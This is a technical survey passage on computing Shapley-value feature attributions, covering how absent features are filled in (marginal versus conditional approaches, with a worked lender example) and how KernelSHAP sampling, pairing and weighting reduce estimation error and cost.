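Their example from image classification shows how much the choice of reference image matters. They kept one explanation of an albatross photograph fixed and changed only the reference image. In the original version of the deletion test, where lower is better, the score was 0.27 with a black reference and 0.98 with a blurred one. But the blurred reference gave the best insertion score, 0.74, compared with 0.20 for black.

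Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found the same problem in a larger study of image classifiers. The deletion test ranked explanation methods very differently depending on the baseline. The insertion rankings were more stable, but on average 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the model's training data. They proved that even for a linear model, the best method on the deletion test can change with the baseline. Replacing features with zero favours methods such as integrated gradients, while adding random noise favours methods that use only the model's gradient.

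An explanation can score well and still be unclear to people. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* compared eight ways of filling in absent features, using 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The zero baseline had better average deletion and insertion scores than drawing whole rows from the data, the option closest to ABS. But reviewers rated its explanations as less clear than average, and those based on whole rows as at least as clear as average. None of the eight reliably improved the reviewers' decisions.

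Mase and colleagues argue that comparing methods can't settle which definition of importance is appropriate, because there are no known true shares to check the results against.

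## 2019 to 2026: the dispute over how to fill in absent features

Much of the dispute over how to define a feature's importance is about which values should replace absent features. ABS follows the marginal approach, so it can combine the target's values with incompatible ones. A larger training set doesn't fix this, because it adds incompatible points as well as compatible ones.

The conditional approach favours values compatible with the features in the coalition. If the coalition contains only age and the target is 20, for example, it favours values typical of 20-year-olds. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values this way in 2017, but their software computes the marginal version. Critics tried to correct the software, while defenders of the marginal approach thought the definition was wrong.

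### The objection to unrealistic inputs

When a hybrid point is unlike the training data, the model has to extrapolate, and its output has little practical relevance. An explanation that averages over such outputs therefore partly describes behaviour that nobody will see when using the model. Jullum and colleagues credit Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland with first identifying this problem and offering ways to estimate the conditional version. Christopher Frye and co-workers share the concern.

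Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give an example much like the linked momentum features in the CERN data. Their model has three features, and the third is the product of the other two, so a hybrid point that takes only the third from a baseline almost always breaks this rule.

Mase and colleagues say there is no reliable way to tell exactly where the range of realistic data ends, which makes it hard to detect and discard unrealistic inputs. Explanations that rely on such inputs can also be manipulated.

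### A feature that the model ignores

The two approaches disagree most clearly about a feature that the model ignores. Suppose a lender's model approves every applicant from district A and rejects everyone else. The data also record whether each applicant belongs to the majority ethnic group, but the model makes no use of this. Let x₁ be 1 for applicants from district A and x₂ be 1 for members of the majority group, so the model is f(x) = x₁. The training set has ten applicants:

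| Number of applicants | x₁ (district A) | x₂ (majority group) | Model output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The target is an approved applicant with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. The mean prediction is 0.5, so there is 0.5 to divide. The two value functions differ for only one coalition:

| Coalition | v(S), marginal | v(S), conditional |
|---|---|---|
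| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {1} | 1 | 1 |
| {2} | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1 |

For {2}, the marginal approach takes the district from all ten applicants, five of whom live in district A. The conditional approach takes it only from the five applicants in the majority group, four of whom live in district A.

With two features, each share is the average of two contributions. The marginal approach gives

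φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5

φ₂ = ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

and the conditional approach gives

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.35

φ₂ = ½(0.8 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.15

Ethnic group gets 0.15 because the Shapley value averages over both orders of learning the two features. Group is informative if we learn it before the district, but adds nothing if we learn it after.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a more extreme case, where the two features always have the same value. The conditional approach then gives each feature 0.25, although the model uses only feature 1. This result satisfies the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to the game, and feature 2 changes the value of a coalition in the conditional game. Guaranteeing a zero for every feature that the model ignores requires an extra condition.

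### The causal defence of the marginal approach

Janzing and colleagues think the conditional approach answers the wrong question. In their view, an explanation should describe how the inputs affect the output, which is a simple causal question for a computer program. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. The characteristics may be related in complicated ways, but an analyst can change one number without changing the others.

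In the language of causal inference, this change is an intervention, which Judea Pearl writes with the word "do". If we learn that an applicant belongs to the majority group, we have reason to think the applicant lives in district A. If we merely type "majority" into the form, nobody moves house. So

E[output | do(inputs in S = target's values)] = average over b of f(target's values on S, b's values elsewhere)

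The right-hand side is the marginal value function. The absent features keep their relationships with one another, as in ABS. The analyst doesn't need to know why ethnic group and district are related, only that the inputs determine the output. Janzing and colleagues therefore warn against trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional averages better. They think Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values incorrectly but wrote software that computes the right quantity.

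This is a good argument about what the program does with any input, but it doesn't show that every input matters. In the earlier case where the two features always agree, the model f(x) = x₁ and a second model, g(x) = x₂, make the same decision about every possible applicant. For the target (1, 1), the marginal shares are (0.5, 0) for f and (0, 0.5) for g, while the conditional shares are (0.25, 0.25) for both. A programmer may need to know which column the model reads. But for someone who cares only about the decisions, the two models are the same, and it is odd for their marginal explanations to have nothing in common.

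### Why Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22

Kumar and colleagues accept the criticisms of both sides. The marginal approach needs predictions for inputs outside the data. The conditional approach avoids this, but the user must also build a model of how the features are related. An exact calculation needs a different conditional distribution for each coalition, or about a million distributions for 20 features.

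The conditional approach also makes the shares depend on which features we list. If we add a third column to the lender's data that is an exact copy of the second, the shares change, even though the model still uses only the district and its predictions stay the same.

| Features listed | Marginal shares | Conditional shares |
|---|---|---|
| district, group | 0.5, 0 | 0.35, 0.15 |
| district, group, copy of group | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.10 |

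Including the copy lowers ethnic group's share from 0.15 to 0.10, and the district loses credit as well. The copy could be an innocent-looking feature that happens to match ethnic group perfectly. Two auditors who disagreed only about whether to list it would report different figures for the same model. Mase and colleagues, who favour giving credit to unused features, acknowledge that listing a close substitute can make a protected feature look less important than it is.

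Frye and co-workers proposed using causal knowledge to deal with such duplicates. Their asymmetric Shapley values drop the symmetry axiom and average only over certain orders, such as those where causes come before their effects. If ethnic group always joins before its copy, the copy adds nothing and gets zero. With equal weight on the three remaining orders, the conditional shares are (0.30, 0.20, 0). Ethnic group gets the copy's credit, but the shares still differ from the original 0.35 and 0.15. Kumar and colleagues object that the results are sensitive to how much the analyst knows about causes.

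### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the better approach depends on the purpose. They recommend the marginal approach for explaining a particular model and the conditional approach for learning about the world that the data describe.

A developer who is debugging the lender's model wants to know which features it uses, so zero is the right share for ethnic group. A rejected applicant who wants to know what to change also needs the marginal shares, since changing a feature the model doesn't use can't help.

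Chen and colleagues tested this second use on data from LendingClub, a company that arranged loans between individuals. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values, and moved up to ten of them to their means, one at a time. The predicted log odds of default fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because the log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features. A feature's marginal Shapley value is therefore exactly how much the log odds change when that feature moves to its mean. The test also changed features that applicants can't change, such as age.

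An auditor looking for indirect discrimination wants to know whether district stands in for ethnic group in the lender's model. The conditional share can reveal this, but the marginal share of ethnic group would be zero however closely the two were related. Chen and colleagues demonstrate the difference with health data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index (BMI). The marginal approach gave BMI no credit, while the conditional approach gave it some because BMI is correlated with features that the model uses.

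A nonzero share is only a sign of association, though, so the 0.15 for ethnic group doesn't show whether the lender has a legitimate reason to favour district A. A simpler comparison of approval rates also reveals the pattern, since the model approves 80% of the majority group and 20% of everyone else. Chen and colleagues likewise note that other methods, such as correlation analysis, can find stand-ins for an excluded feature. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) computes both kinds of Shapley value for an audit tool, without choosing between them, and compares the results on four prediction tasks from US census data.

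Scientists may fit a model only to learn about the data. Chen and colleagues used measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They fitted a lasso regression and ranked the genes by the average size of their shares, once with conditional shares and once with marginal ones. Up to each position in the list, the conditional ranking included more of the 40 genes. A lasso tends to select one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest, and the conditional approach gives some credit to the omitted ones. But Chen and colleagues could also spread the credit with marginal shares by replacing the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that tends to keep correlated features together. Researchers who want related genes to share credit can therefore change the model instead of the explanation.

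### Estimating the conditional averages

In practice, users of the conditional approach have to estimate how each feature depends on the others. The shapr package offers several ways to do this, which Jullum and colleagues describe:

- The empirical method is closest to ABS. It averages over the same hybrid points but gives more weight to training points that resemble the target on the features in the coalition.
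- The Gaussian method assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, which provides a formula for every conditional distribution. A variant, the Gaussian copula, keeps each feature's own distribution and uses the normal one only for the relationships between features.
- The ctree method fits a decision tree for each coalition and draws the absent values from training points in the same leaf as the target. With ten features, this takes 1,022 trees.
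- The vaeac method trains one neural network to fill in any set of missing features.
- The regression methods skip the filling-in. They train a new model to predict the original model's output from only the features in the coalition, using either one regression per coalition or a single regression for all of them.

The regression methods use the original model's outputs only at real training points, so they involve no hybrid points. In the lender example, a regression on ethnic group alone would predict 0.8 for the majority group, which is the conditional value of {2}. However, errors in the regression model carry over into the explanation.

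To compare methods, shapr reports the average squared difference between the model's prediction for each explained case and the estimated v(S), taken over many coalitions. The true conditional average would minimise this score in expectation, so a lower score suggests a better estimate. The lowest achievable score is unknown for real data, so users can rank the methods but can't tell whether the best one is good enough. The score also measures errors in v(S), some of which may cancel in the Shapley values. Jullum and colleagues report that, in a large simulation study, methods with lower scores tended to have smaller errors in the Shapley values.

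### Cohort Shapley and its similarity thresholds

Cohort Shapley avoids hybrid points by averaging the predictions for real people who are similar to the target on the features in the coalition. In the lender example, if "similar" means "equal", these averages are the same four values as under the conditional approach, so the shares are again 0.35 and 0.15.

For continuous features, the user has to decide how close is close enough. Suppose the thresholds are so strict that nobody resembles the target on even one feature. The average for every coalition except the empty one then covers only the target, so v(S) = f(t) for all of them. Whichever feature joins first gets all the credit, and each comes first equally often, so every feature gets the same share:

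φᵢ = [f(t) − mean prediction] / d

This gives no information about the model. If the thresholds are so loose that everyone counts as similar, all the shares are zero. Useful thresholds lie in between. Mase and colleagues suggest dividing a continuous feature into a modest number of ranges, and cite research on related problems where using more than about five or ten ranges brought little benefit. They concede that the ranges can seem arbitrary, but consider them more transparent than using another black box to model how the features are related.

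Because cohort Shapley needs only a list of predictions, it works on proprietary models that outsiders cannot run. Mase and colleagues applied it to COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, using data on 5,278 Black and White defendants in Florida. Although COMPAS did not use race as an input, race had a positive share of the prediction for every Black defendant and a negative share for every White defendant. Mase and colleagues also explained the prediction errors (actual minus predicted reoffending). On average, race accounted for −0.036 of the error for Black defendants and +0.054 for White defendants, so the tool tended to overestimate the risk for Black defendants and underestimate it for White defendants.

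They warn that these data are probably inadequate for judging the merits of COMPAS. They also cite research that found no evidence that the scores depend on race except through age and criminal history. That finding is compatible with their own, because a conditional method gives race credit for its association with those features.

### Excluding or down-weighting distant hybrid points

Another option is to keep the marginal approach but ignore hybrid points far from the data. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) proposed one version, ManifoldShap, in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*. The user chooses a region that counts as realistic, for instance by training a classifier to recognise unusual inputs. The value of a coalition is then the average model output over the hybrid points inside that region, so outputs elsewhere don't affect the explanation.

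The result depends heavily on the region. In the lender example, a region that contains all four combinations of district and group gives the marginal shares, 0.5 and 0. If the region leaves out the two combinations that each describe only one applicant in ten, the only hybrid points left for the coalition {2} have x₁ = 1, so v({2}) rises to 1. The shares become 0.25 and 0.25, and the feature the model ignores gets even more credit than under the conditional approach. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller region gives more protection from unrealistic inputs but makes the shares a less accurate measure of what each input does to the output.

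One test simulated two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that used only the first, then explained 500 predictions. The ignored feature received the larger share of the credit in 4% of cases with ManifoldShap, in more than 30% with the conditional approach, and never with the marginal approach. Taufiq and colleagues treat the marginal shares as the correct answer here, which favours a method designed to approximate them. Someone who wanted credit to follow correlation would score the results differently.

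Chih-Kuan Yeh and co-workers had suggested a softer rule in 2022, which multiplies the model's output at each hybrid point by the probability density of the data there, so that rare combinations have little effect. But the Shapley values then explain the product of the model and the density, which Taufiq and colleagues show can be badly misleading. Suppose the two features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model is exp(x₁²/2). The density contains the factor exp(−x₁²/2), which cancels the model's output exactly. The product then depends only on x₂, so x₁, the only feature the model uses, gets a Shapley value of zero.

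### Positions in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Jullum and colleagues still considered accurate conditional estimates essential for understanding how features contribute to predictions. They also reported that almost all other software computes only the marginal version, which is simpler and faster.

Herren and colleagues doubt that anyone can settle the dispute, because the distribution of the absent features is part of the quantity being estimated. In their linear example, the shares are −2, 1.5 and 0.5 when the features are independent and centred on zero. With correlations between 0.5 and 0.9, the conditional shares are −0.39, −0.03 and 0.41. The share of x₂ almost disappears, mainly because a high x₂ usually comes with a high x₁, which lowers the output. More data can't show which set of shares the user should want, although it can make the estimates in either set more precise.

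Language models raise a further difficulty because even a plausible replacement for a word brings its own meaning. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, studies a classifier that labels the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. One of the texts used to explain this prediction is "plot is fun but brief", to which the classifier assigns a 3% probability of being negative. Replacing "plot" with "practice" raises that probability to 51%. Because "practice" pushes the output further towards "negative" than "plot" does, "plot" can seem to make the review more positive. Lu finds that both random and conditional replacements can mislead in this way, and proposes giving more weight to replacements that reveal little about the label.

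## 2020 to 2026: reducing the error from sampled coalitions

A model with many features has too many coalitions to evaluate, no matter how users fill in absent features. ABS removes the error from using too few baselines, but not the error from leaving out coalitions. In the running example, if we use all three training points as baselines but fit the regression only to the three single-feature coalitions, the shares are (−⅓, 2⅔, ⅔) instead of (0, 3, 0).

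Since 2020, researchers have worked out how large the error from sampling coalitions tends to be and found several ways to reduce it without running the model more times.

### Two ways to use a random sample

The simplest version of KernelSHAP draws coalitions at random, with probabilities proportional to the Shapley kernel, and fits an ordinary regression in which a coalition drawn twice counts twice. Merrick and Taly asked in 2019 whether this gives unbiased shares. In a 2020 analysis, Covert and Lee found the question hard to answer because the regression uses the sample in two places.

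In the closed-form solution, the matrix A depends on the coalitions and their weights, and the list c also depends on their values v(S). The original estimator computes both from the sampled coalitions. But over all coalitions, A depends only on the number of features, so we can calculate it exactly. Covert and Lee therefore proposed a second estimator that uses the exact A and estimates only c. It estimates c by averaging m independent draws, so the shares are unbiased and their variance is proportional to 1/m.

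Using the exact A usually makes the shares less accurate. For example, if the value function is exactly 3z₁ + 3z₂ + 2z₃ and we draw {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, the values are 3, 3 and 5. The original estimator solves φ₁ = 3, φ₂ = 3 and φ₁ + φ₃ = 5, which gives the correct shares, (3, 3, 2). The unbiased estimator gives about (5.3, 0.3, 2.3). The difference arises because feature 1 is in two of the three draws and feature 2 is in only one. In the original estimator, this imbalance affects both A and c, so it cancels. The unbiased estimator uses the exact A, so the imbalance in c distorts the shares.

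Covert and Lee measured both estimators on models trained on census, bank marketing and German credit data. They explained 100 predictions from each data set and repeated each explanation 100 times, using 256 draws each time. The original estimator's average variance was 0.0007, 0.0006 and 0.0002 on the three data sets, compared with 0.0208, 0.0125 and 0.2561 for the unbiased one. The original estimator's measured bias rounded to zero on all three, so they recommend it even though it has not been proved unbiased.

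Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, answered no to Merrick and Taly's question. A random sample may contain too few different coalitions to determine the shares, so there may be no single estimate to average. This objection is technical, since it doesn't show that the estimates are systematically too high or too low when the sample does determine the shares. Mayer and Wüthrich also proved that the original estimator's typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, which Covert and Lee had only observed.

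### Deciding when to stop

A reviewer of the 2017 paper asked how many model outputs a user needs. Covert and Lee propose sampling until the largest standard error among the shares is a small fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest shares. For the unbiased estimator, they calculate the standard errors with a formula. For the original estimator, they divide the draws into batches, compute the shares from each batch, and scale down the variance between batches to account for the larger size of the whole sample.

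The same calculation gives a forecast of how many draws are needed. Suppose the shares range from −2 to 8, so that the 1% rule requires a standard error of 0.1. If the largest standard error is 0.3 after 1,000 draws, it has to fall to a third of that, which takes nine times as many draws, or 9,000 in all. In tests, the forecasts tended to be too high early on and became more accurate as the draws accumulated.

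The rule works badly when the shares are nearly equal. For the model x₁x₂x₄ + 2x₃, with the target (2, 3, 1, 1) and a baseline of zeros, all four exact shares are 2. The gap between the estimates is entirely sampling error and shrinks as fast as the standard error, so the ratio never settles below 1%, however accurate the shares become. A user can avoid this by setting the tolerance in the units of the model's output.

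### Pairing each coalition with its complement

Covert and Lee's most effective change was paired sampling, which evaluates each sampled coalition together with its complement. For 100 predictions from each of four data sets, they compared the number of samples that each estimator needs for the same accuracy. The fourth data set has 100 genes from breast cancer patients. The table sets the best estimator at 1:

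| Estimator | Census | Bank | German credit | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |
| Unbiased, paired | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
| Original | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| Original, paired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On average, pairing made the original estimator about nine times as fast. Covert and Lee's pseudocode counts each pair as one sample, although a pair requires two values of v. If the experiment counted samples the same way, the speedup measured in model outputs is half as large, about 4.5 times.

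We can see why pairing helps by working out what a pair contributes to the regression. Let R be the complement of S and V the value of the full coalition, with v(∅) subtracted from every value. The fitted values for S and R must add up to V, so the two squared errors are smallest together when the shares of the features in S add up to

½ × [ v(S) + V − v(R) ]

Here v(S) is what the features in S add when they join first, and V − v(R) is what they add when they join last. Using the pair averages these two amounts. In the running example with the zero baseline, feature 1 adds 0 if it joins first and 8 − 2 = 6 if it joins last. The average is 3, which is its exact share.

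### When 2d coalitions are enough

This agreement holds for every model without interactions above second order. As in the proof of Shapley's theorem, any game is a sum of simple games, each of which adds its value only when every feature in a certain group is present. The order of an interaction is the number of features in its group, and the Shapley value divides the interaction's value equally among those features.

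Consider a group of two features. If both are in S, the features in S add the group's whole value whether they join first or last. If only one is in S, they add nothing when they join first and the whole value when they join last, which averages to half. In both cases the pair credits S with exactly what the Shapley value gives its members. Taking S to be a single feature, we get

φᵢ = ½ × [ v({i}) + V − v(all features except i) ]

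The d coalitions of one feature and the d coalitions that lack only one feature therefore give all the shares exactly. Herren and colleagues demonstrate this with matrices for six features in the August 2026 version of their paper. When they fit the regression to only the 12 coalitions of size 1 and size 5, each feature's coefficient includes half of every two-feature interaction involving that feature, as it does with all 62 coalitions.

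The reduction in coalitions grows quickly with the number of features. For 30 features, 60 coalitions replace about a billion. The result also covers ABS, because averaging games over many baselines can't raise the order of their interactions. Under the marginal approach, it applies to any forest whose trees have depth at most two, however many trees there are.

Mayer and Wüthrich prove a more general version that isn't limited to the smallest and largest coalitions. Any d − 1 coalitions and their complements are enough, as long as no pair repeats information the others already provide.

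### How third-order interactions break the result

In a group of three features, a single member adds nothing when it joins first and the whole value when it joins last. These average to a half, but the member's Shapley value is a third. Two members together also average a half, although their Shapley values add up to two thirds. Pairs that separate one member from the other two therefore give the wrong total for S, and the errors cancel only when we combine enough coalitions with the right weights.

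The model x₁x₂x₄ + 2x₃ shows the effect. With the eight coalitions of one or three features, the pair formula gives 3 each for features 1, 2 and 4, and 2 for feature 3. These four values add up to 11, but the total must be 8, so the regression subtracts ¾ from each. The result is (2.25, 2.25, 1.25, 2.25) instead of (2, 2, 2, 2). Feature 3 has the largest error, although it doesn't interact with any other feature.

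The error for the members of the group grows with the number of features. If a model with 30 features has one third-order interaction, and we use only the 60 smallest and largest coalitions, each of the three members gets about 48% of the interaction's value instead of 33%. The attribution for each of the other 27 features is too low by about 1.7% of that value.

Herren and colleagues conclude that starting with the smallest and largest coalitions works well when low-order interactions dominate, but they note that users rarely know this in advance. Mayer and Wüthrich's result suggests a way to check, which is to compare the answers from different sets of pairs. In the four-feature example, the pairs that start from {1}, {2} and {3} give (3, 3, 2, 0), while those that start from {2}, {3} and {4} give (0, 3, 2, 3). The two answers would agree if there were no interactions above second order.

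Sampling orders of the features avoids one of these errors. If features 1 to 4 join in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and then in reverse, their average contributions are (3, 0, 2, 3). Feature 3 gets its correct share because it adds 2 in any order. Mayer and Wüthrich prove more generally that when a model is a sum of parts that share no features, a single order gives each part the correct total. KernelSHAP does not guarantee this. In one example with five features, KernelSHAP with 100 random pairs gave the first feature −0.859 instead of −0.815, although that feature took part only in a second-order interaction. One order and its reverse gave the exact value for the first feature, but 1.48 instead of 0.60 for the fourth.

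Neither sampling orders nor sampling coalitions is clearly more efficient. In a test with ten features, sampled orders had much smaller errors than KernelSHAP for the same number of samples. But an order and its reverse require about 20 values of v, while a pair of coalitions requires two. After adjusting for this, Mayer and Wüthrich found KernelSHAP more efficient.

### Filling one size at a time

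Because the coalitions are random, two runs can also explain the same prediction differently. Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023), in *Shaping Up SHAP*, explained one prediction about a dry bean 20 times, using 200 coalitions and limiting each explanation to four features. They measured stability by dividing the number of features that appeared in all the explanations by the number that appeared in at least one. The score was 0.74, where 1 means the same features appeared every time.

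They group coalitions into layers. Layer 1 contains the coalitions with one feature present or one absent, layer 2 those with two present or two absent, and so on. With 15 features and a budget of 1,200 coalitions, the SHAP software lists layers 1 and 2 in full and then draws the other 960 from everything that is left:

| Layer | Coalitions | SHAP software | Layer by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
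| 2 | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| 3 | 910 | random | 910 |
| 4 | 2,730 | random | 50 |
| 5 to 7 | 28,886 | random | 0 |

Kelodjou and colleagues instead fill each layer completely before moving to the next, so only the last 50 coalitions are random. With a budget of exactly 30, 240 or 1,150, no coalition is random, so every run gives the same explanation. They report that this doesn't reduce the explanations' fidelity to the model, and they also propose using layer 1 alone as a fast attribution method.

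A stable explanation can still be wrong. In the four-feature example, layer 1 gives feature 3 the same incorrect share, 1.25, on every run, so a stopping rule based on variation between runs would detect no error. Olsen and Jullum (2024) tried a similar rule in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* and found that it worked well when the budget ended exactly at a complete layer, but erratically when the last layer was only partly filled.

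### Correcting the weights of sampled coalitions

Olsen and Jullum focused mainly on the weights. When KernelSHAP draws coalitions with replacement, it weights each one in the regression by the number of times it was drawn, which depends partly on chance. This probably caused the error in Mayer and Wüthrich's five-feature example. Five features have only 15 pairs of coalitions, and 100 random pairs will usually include all of them. If they did here, the right weights would have made the shares exact.

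Simply replacing the counts with the Shapley kernel doesn't work for a small sample. The few middle-sized coalitions in the sample have to stand in for the many that are missing, so they need more weight than the kernel gives them. Olsen and Jullum use the count we would expect for a coalition, given that it came up at least once. For r random pairs, this makes the weight proportional to

p / [1 − (1 − 2p)ʳ]

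where p is the coalition's probability in a single draw. The denominator is the chance that the coalition or its complement comes up at all.

With ten features, for example, the Shapley kernel gives a coalition of one feature 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. After 50 random pairs, a given coalition of one feature has an 87% chance of having been sampled, and a coalition of five has a 3% chance. The corrected weights differ by a factor of only 2.2. As the sample grows, both chances approach 100% and the ratio of the corrected weights approaches 70.

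Olsen and Jullum also found that version 0.46.0 of the SHAP software doesn't pair coalitions that contain exactly half the features. They couldn't tell whether this was deliberate. Pairing these coalitions too made the shares more accurate when the number of features was even.

They tested the changes on simulated data with 10 and 20 features and on red wine ratings with 11 features. When they combined both changes with the SHAP software's practice of listing the smallest and largest coalitions first, they needed 5% to 50% fewer coalitions than the software did for the same average error. They needed 25% to 50% fewer than with ordinary paired sampling, and 50% to 95% fewer than with unpaired sampling. In one case with 10 features, 250 coalitions were as accurate as the software's 500.

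The number of coalitions needed still varied widely. For the wine data, where the average share was about 0.04, reducing the average error to 0.003 took around 800 of the 2,048 coalitions. For the 20-feature model, Olsen and Jullum considered between 2,000 and 300,000 coalitions sufficient, with more needed when the features were strongly correlated. All these experiments used the conditional approach. The corrections also apply to the marginal approach, and so to ABS, but the savings there may differ.

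### A mistake in the R package's weights

The regression weights matter even when the regression covers every coalition. In July 2025, ModelOriented, which publishes the R package kernelshap, corrected an error in how the package calculated these weights (ModelOriented, 2025). In the release notes, it describes the resulting differences as typically very small and reports that models with interactions of up to second order were unaffected. It adds that the package's exact KernelSHAP values now match its exact values from feature orders, which suggests that they did not always match before.

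The pair formula explains why the mistake did not affect second-order models. For these models, each pair gives a correct equation for the shares, so the regression can satisfy all the equations at once, and the pairs' weights do not matter as long as a coalition and its complement have equal weights. With third-order interactions the equations conflict and the solution depends on the weights, which is why equal weights gave wrong shares in the four-feature example, even with all 14 coalitions. Testing the package only on models with two-feature interactions could not have revealed the mistake.

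### Leverage scores and a guarantee

In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) recommend drawing coalitions in proportion to their leverage scores instead of the Shapley kernel, a method Musco and Witter introduced in 2025. A coalition's leverage score measures how strongly its value can influence the fit. For KernelSHAP, the score of a coalition of s features is 1 / C(d, s), so the method picks a size from 1 to d − 1, each equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size. The regression divides each Shapley weight by the coalition's probability of being drawn, so that frequently drawn coalitions don't count too much.

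With 30 features, 26% of the coalitions drawn from the Shapley kernel have size 1 or 29, compared with 7% under leverage scores. Sampling by leverage scores draws more coalitions of middle sizes, which make up most of the possible coalitions.

This method comes with a guarantee. For a sample whose size is of the order of

d log(d/δ) + d/(εδ)

the fitted shares have, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, a weighted squared error over all coalitions that is at most 1 + ε times the lowest possible error. Doubling the number of features slightly more than doubles this sample size, whereas it squares the number of coalitions. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so it doesn't tell a user exactly how many coalitions to evaluate.

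The guarantee limits the squared error of the fit, which also limits the errors in the shares. With the 1988 weights, the squared error of any shares with the correct total exceeds the minimum by d − 1 times the sum of their squared deviations from the Shapley values. In the running example, the shares (4, 4, 0) deviate from (3, 3, 2) by 1, 1 and −2, whose squares add up to 6. Their squared error is 48, which exceeds the minimum of 36 by 2 × 6. If ε is 0.1, the guarantee allows an excess of 3.6, so the squared deviations can add up to at most 1.8. When a model is far from additive, the minimum error is large, so the guarantee allows larger deviations.

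### Fitting more than a straight line

Fumagalli and colleagues then replaced the linear function in the regression with a polynomial that includes products such as z₁z₂. After fitting it, they split each product's coefficient equally among its features and added each share to that feature's own coefficient. This gives the exact Shapley values when the regression includes every coalition. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) explains this geometrically. Both regressions are projections, and the polynomial one projects the game onto a larger space that contains the linear functions.

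With paired sampling, the linear regression provably gives exactly the same shares as fitting a polynomial with all products of two features, provided the sample is large enough to fit the polynomial. This explains why pairing helps for every kind of model, not only those for which it gives exact answers. The linear regression also needs fewer coalitions, since it can start from d + 1 while the polynomial needs more than d²/2.

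Improving on paired KernelSHAP therefore requires products of at least three features. Fumagalli and colleagues tested this on 15 models with 8 to 101 features, explaining 30 predictions from each with up to 20,000 coalitions. Third-order products gave the most accurate shares on five of the tabular data sets, which had between 8 and 30 features. The polynomial has 469 coefficients for 14 features but 36,050 for 60, more than 20,000 coalitions can determine. With 60 or more features, Fumagalli and colleagues could include only some of the products, and the gains were smaller. The only method with comparable accuracy fitted decision trees to the sampled values, and it had an advantage because the tabular models were also made of trees.

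All these sampling rules treat the features alike and set the probabilities before running the model. *ShapleyOG*, published in November 2026, identifies this as a common limitation. If only five of 100 features affect the output, a rule based on coalition size will still use model runs on the other 95. *ShapleyOG* and *ShaplEIG* (2026) both fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value of untried coalitions and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. *ShaplEIG* uses Bayesian experimental design, which selects new measurements by how much information they are likely to provide.

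Herren and colleagues caution that Gaussian processes, which come from fields where each run is slow and the inputs are few, are not always practical for explaining models with hundreds of features. But ABS makes every coalition slow to evaluate, because each v(S) requires one model output per training point. With a large training set, a method that takes extra time to choose coalitions may still be faster overall.

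## 2022 to 2026: how many baselines are enough, and what they cost

KernelSHAP runs the model on one hybrid point for each combination of a coalition and a baseline. With m coalitions and n baselines, explaining one target takes about m × n model outputs. If every training point serves as both a baseline and a target, the total is about m × n², so doubling the training set quadruples that number. Sampling coalitions reduces m. Users can also reduce n, but the result is then an estimate of ABS.

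The Titanic and Boston data show how quickly the numbers grow:

| | Titanic | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 6 | 13 |
| Coalitions | 64 | 8,192 |
| Data points | 1,045 | 506 |
| Outputs for one target, mean baseline | 64 | 8,192 |
| Outputs for one target, ABS | 66,880 | 4.1 million |
| Outputs for all targets, mean baseline | 66,880 | 4.1 million |
| Outputs for all targets, ABS | 70 million | 2.1 billion |

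These counts are slightly too high because the hybrid point for the full coalition is the target itself for every baseline, and the empty coalition gives the same outputs for every target.

### Running times on the Titanic and Boston data

Mase and colleagues timed three methods on a desktop PC, explaining every point in each data set:

| Data set | Cohort Shapley | Mean baseline | ABS | ABS time ÷ mean-baseline time |
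|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 6.27 s | 21.58 s | 32.7 s | 1.5 |
| Boston | 1,410.6 s | 9,489.9 s | 20,994.8 s | 2.2 |

Cohort Shapley was the fastest, probably because it only averages predictions the model has already made. ABS took surprisingly little extra time compared with the mean baseline, given that it uses 1,045 times as many hybrid points on the Titanic data and 506 times as many on the Boston data. If time had grown in proportion, the Boston run would have taken about 56 days instead of six hours.

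Mase and colleagues don't explain these ratios. A plausible reason is that each call to the model has a fixed overhead, and their program sent the hybrid points for all the baselines in one call. On that assumption, the Boston times imply about 2.3 milliseconds per call plus 5.5 microseconds per row, so the overhead takes nearly all the time with one baseline and slightly less than half with 506. Alternatively, the program may not have evaluated every coalition against every baseline.

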